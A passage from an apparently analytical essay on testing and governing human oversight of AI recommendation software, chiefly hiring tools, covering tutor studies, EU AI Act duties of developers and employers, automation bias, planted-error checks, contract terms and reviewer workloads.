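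In week nine the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later and send messages to students. They also received feedback on their comments, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written.

The filter helped tutors find conversations worth their time, and sharing gave them a sense of community. All but one gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers understanding the task and its effects. Yet in the final workshop, all eight said they still didn't know whether their interventions mattered. The assistant was revised only once in three months, so they did not regularly see their comments lead to changes.

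They also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that a screen can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone responsible for the system has to set that standard.

The study had no comparison group, the tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, and nobody measured how many of the assistant's errors they caught. The study still identifies a problem that inspecting the screen could miss. A hiring platform could thank a recruiter for every override while the developer never read her reasons. To detect this, an assessor would have to follow an override from her screen to the developer and check whether anything changed.

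### Cost, updates and daily use

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that experiments with users take substantial expertise. A company that hires five people a year is unlikely to have that expertise, and even a test of 500 cases would take its recruiter more than a working day.

Developers could spread the cost by testing their standard settings with recruiters from several customers. If a test cost €40,000 and 200 customers shared it, each would pay €200. A small employer could rely on the result as long as it kept the tested settings and gave its recruiters as much time per case as those in the test had. An employer that halved the time would need its own test.

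If every change required a new assessment, developers might keep a bad interface to avoid the expense. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this by distinguishing a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment, from changes the developer planned for in the original assessment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that developers should answer about this boundary, including how they will reassess oversight after changing the model, the data or the user interface. A developer might test cut-offs from 55 to 75 and let customers choose within that range. The developer would also need to test moving the CV behind a link, but not changing the colours of a menu.

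An interface can also pass its test and fail months later. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research that links growing reliance to systems that give direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing people after repeated exposure and monitoring them once the system is in use.

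Some of this change can happen within an hour. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, people who saw recommendations, with or without an explanation, required less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. They received feedback only on the first ten, but so did people without AI, who did not change significantly.

Planting a few errors every day would reveal a decline in the share that recruiters catch. If five recruiters each judged two planted errors a day, the company would have 200 results after 20 working days. A catch rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. At a minute per case, the test would take each recruiter two minutes a day.

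### When the developer builds the screen and the employer configures it

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) divide responsibility according to what each organisation controls. Builders control whether people can inspect and steer the software, while deployers control whether those people have enough time, authority and resources. Passi and Singh base this division on fieldwork with AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, but it also fits hiring software.

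Some parts of the screen depend on both the developer and the employer. Suppose a developer offers a setting that requires recruiters to give reasons only when they override the system, and the employer turns it on. If recruiters stop overriding, the developer can say the setting was optional, and the employer can say the developer offered it. A workable rule would make the developer responsible for testing its defaults and every option it offers, and the employer responsible for the options it chooses and the workload it sets.

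The AI Act makes a similar division. Its text, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for the oversight measures that developers specify. A developer can therefore recommend two minutes per application but cannot make the employer allow that time.

An employer can also take on the developer's legal duties if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies the system, or builds an agent to sift CVs, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Choosing a cut-off from a menu is unlikely to count as a substantial modification if the developer planned for customers to do so. Involving a recruiter doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant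 to that classification.

### Where the positions really divide

Much of the disagreement depends on how many errors come from the model and how many from the screen. In the experiment with chest X-rays, the choice of model mattered far more than whether clinicians saw a heatmap. That favours assessing the model first, but the researchers had deliberately made one model bad, and a heatmap is only one feature of a screen. A fairer comparison would use two models that a hospital might buy and two screens that differ in when they show the advice.

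Green's argument depends most on whether reviewers know anything the software doesn't. The hotline staff did, but the students who adjusted predictions of test results did not. An institution could test this by giving staff the files without the software's output and checking whether they recognise cases the software gets wrong.

The case for a single assessment before release also depends on whether reviewers' performance lasts. If catch rates stay stable for a year, an annual test would be enough, but if they fall within weeks, an applicant would learn little from a certificate about the recruiter who handles his case.

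No experiment can settle which uses of software are unacceptable even when the software works. Someone who believes that the police should never use facial recognition won't change their mind if they learn that officers catch 90% of false matches.

### What institutions can do without a regulator

A hospital or employer has the most influence before it signs a contract. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure audit rights, including access to records of incidents and independent review. A contract for hiring software could add terms about the screen:

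| Contract term | What the employer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Results of tests with recruiters, including the errors they missed | Compare products on more than the model's accuracy |
| An option to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a view | Reduce anchoring |
| Logs of what the screen showed as well as what the recruiter clicked | Reconstruct a disputed decision |
| Notice before the developer changes the model, layout or defaults | Test again before the change takes effect |
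| Permission to plant wrong recommendations | Measure whether recruiters still catch errors |

A small employer may not be able to negotiate these terms alone, but a group of hospitals or public bodies buying together might.

Organisations can set staffing limits without the developer's cooperation. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods after demanding decisions. Suppose a platform flags 6,000 posts a day and a proper review takes 30 seconds. Reviewing them all would take ten moderators five hours each. Six moderators working the same hours could review 3,600 posts properly or spend only 18 seconds on each of the 6,000. The platform should choose between these options before the queue builds up, rather than leave moderators to speed up.

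A pilot lets an institution withdraw a system before staff depend on it. In an invented example, *GreenZ* (2026) describes software that suggests triage categories to care coordinators. If the coordinators override more than 30% of its suggestions after 90 days, the team reviews whether to remove or replace the feature. Setting such a rule in advance makes it harder to excuse bad results, but this rule would miss a bad system whose suggestions everyone accepts. The team should also set a minimum share of planted errors that coordinators must catch. Roy and colleagues recommend small pilots to calibrate hiring software for each kind of job.

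Institutions could also publish how many recommendations reviewers overrode, how many people appealed and how many won. They should give counts as well as percentages, which the Medicare Advantage insurers did not have to do. They should add the error rate in a random sample of decisions, because managers could improve the other figures by encouraging harmless overrides or making the appeals process harder to find.

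Companies with poor results have the least reason to publish them. A law could require every large deployer to report these figures without prescribing any feature of the screen.
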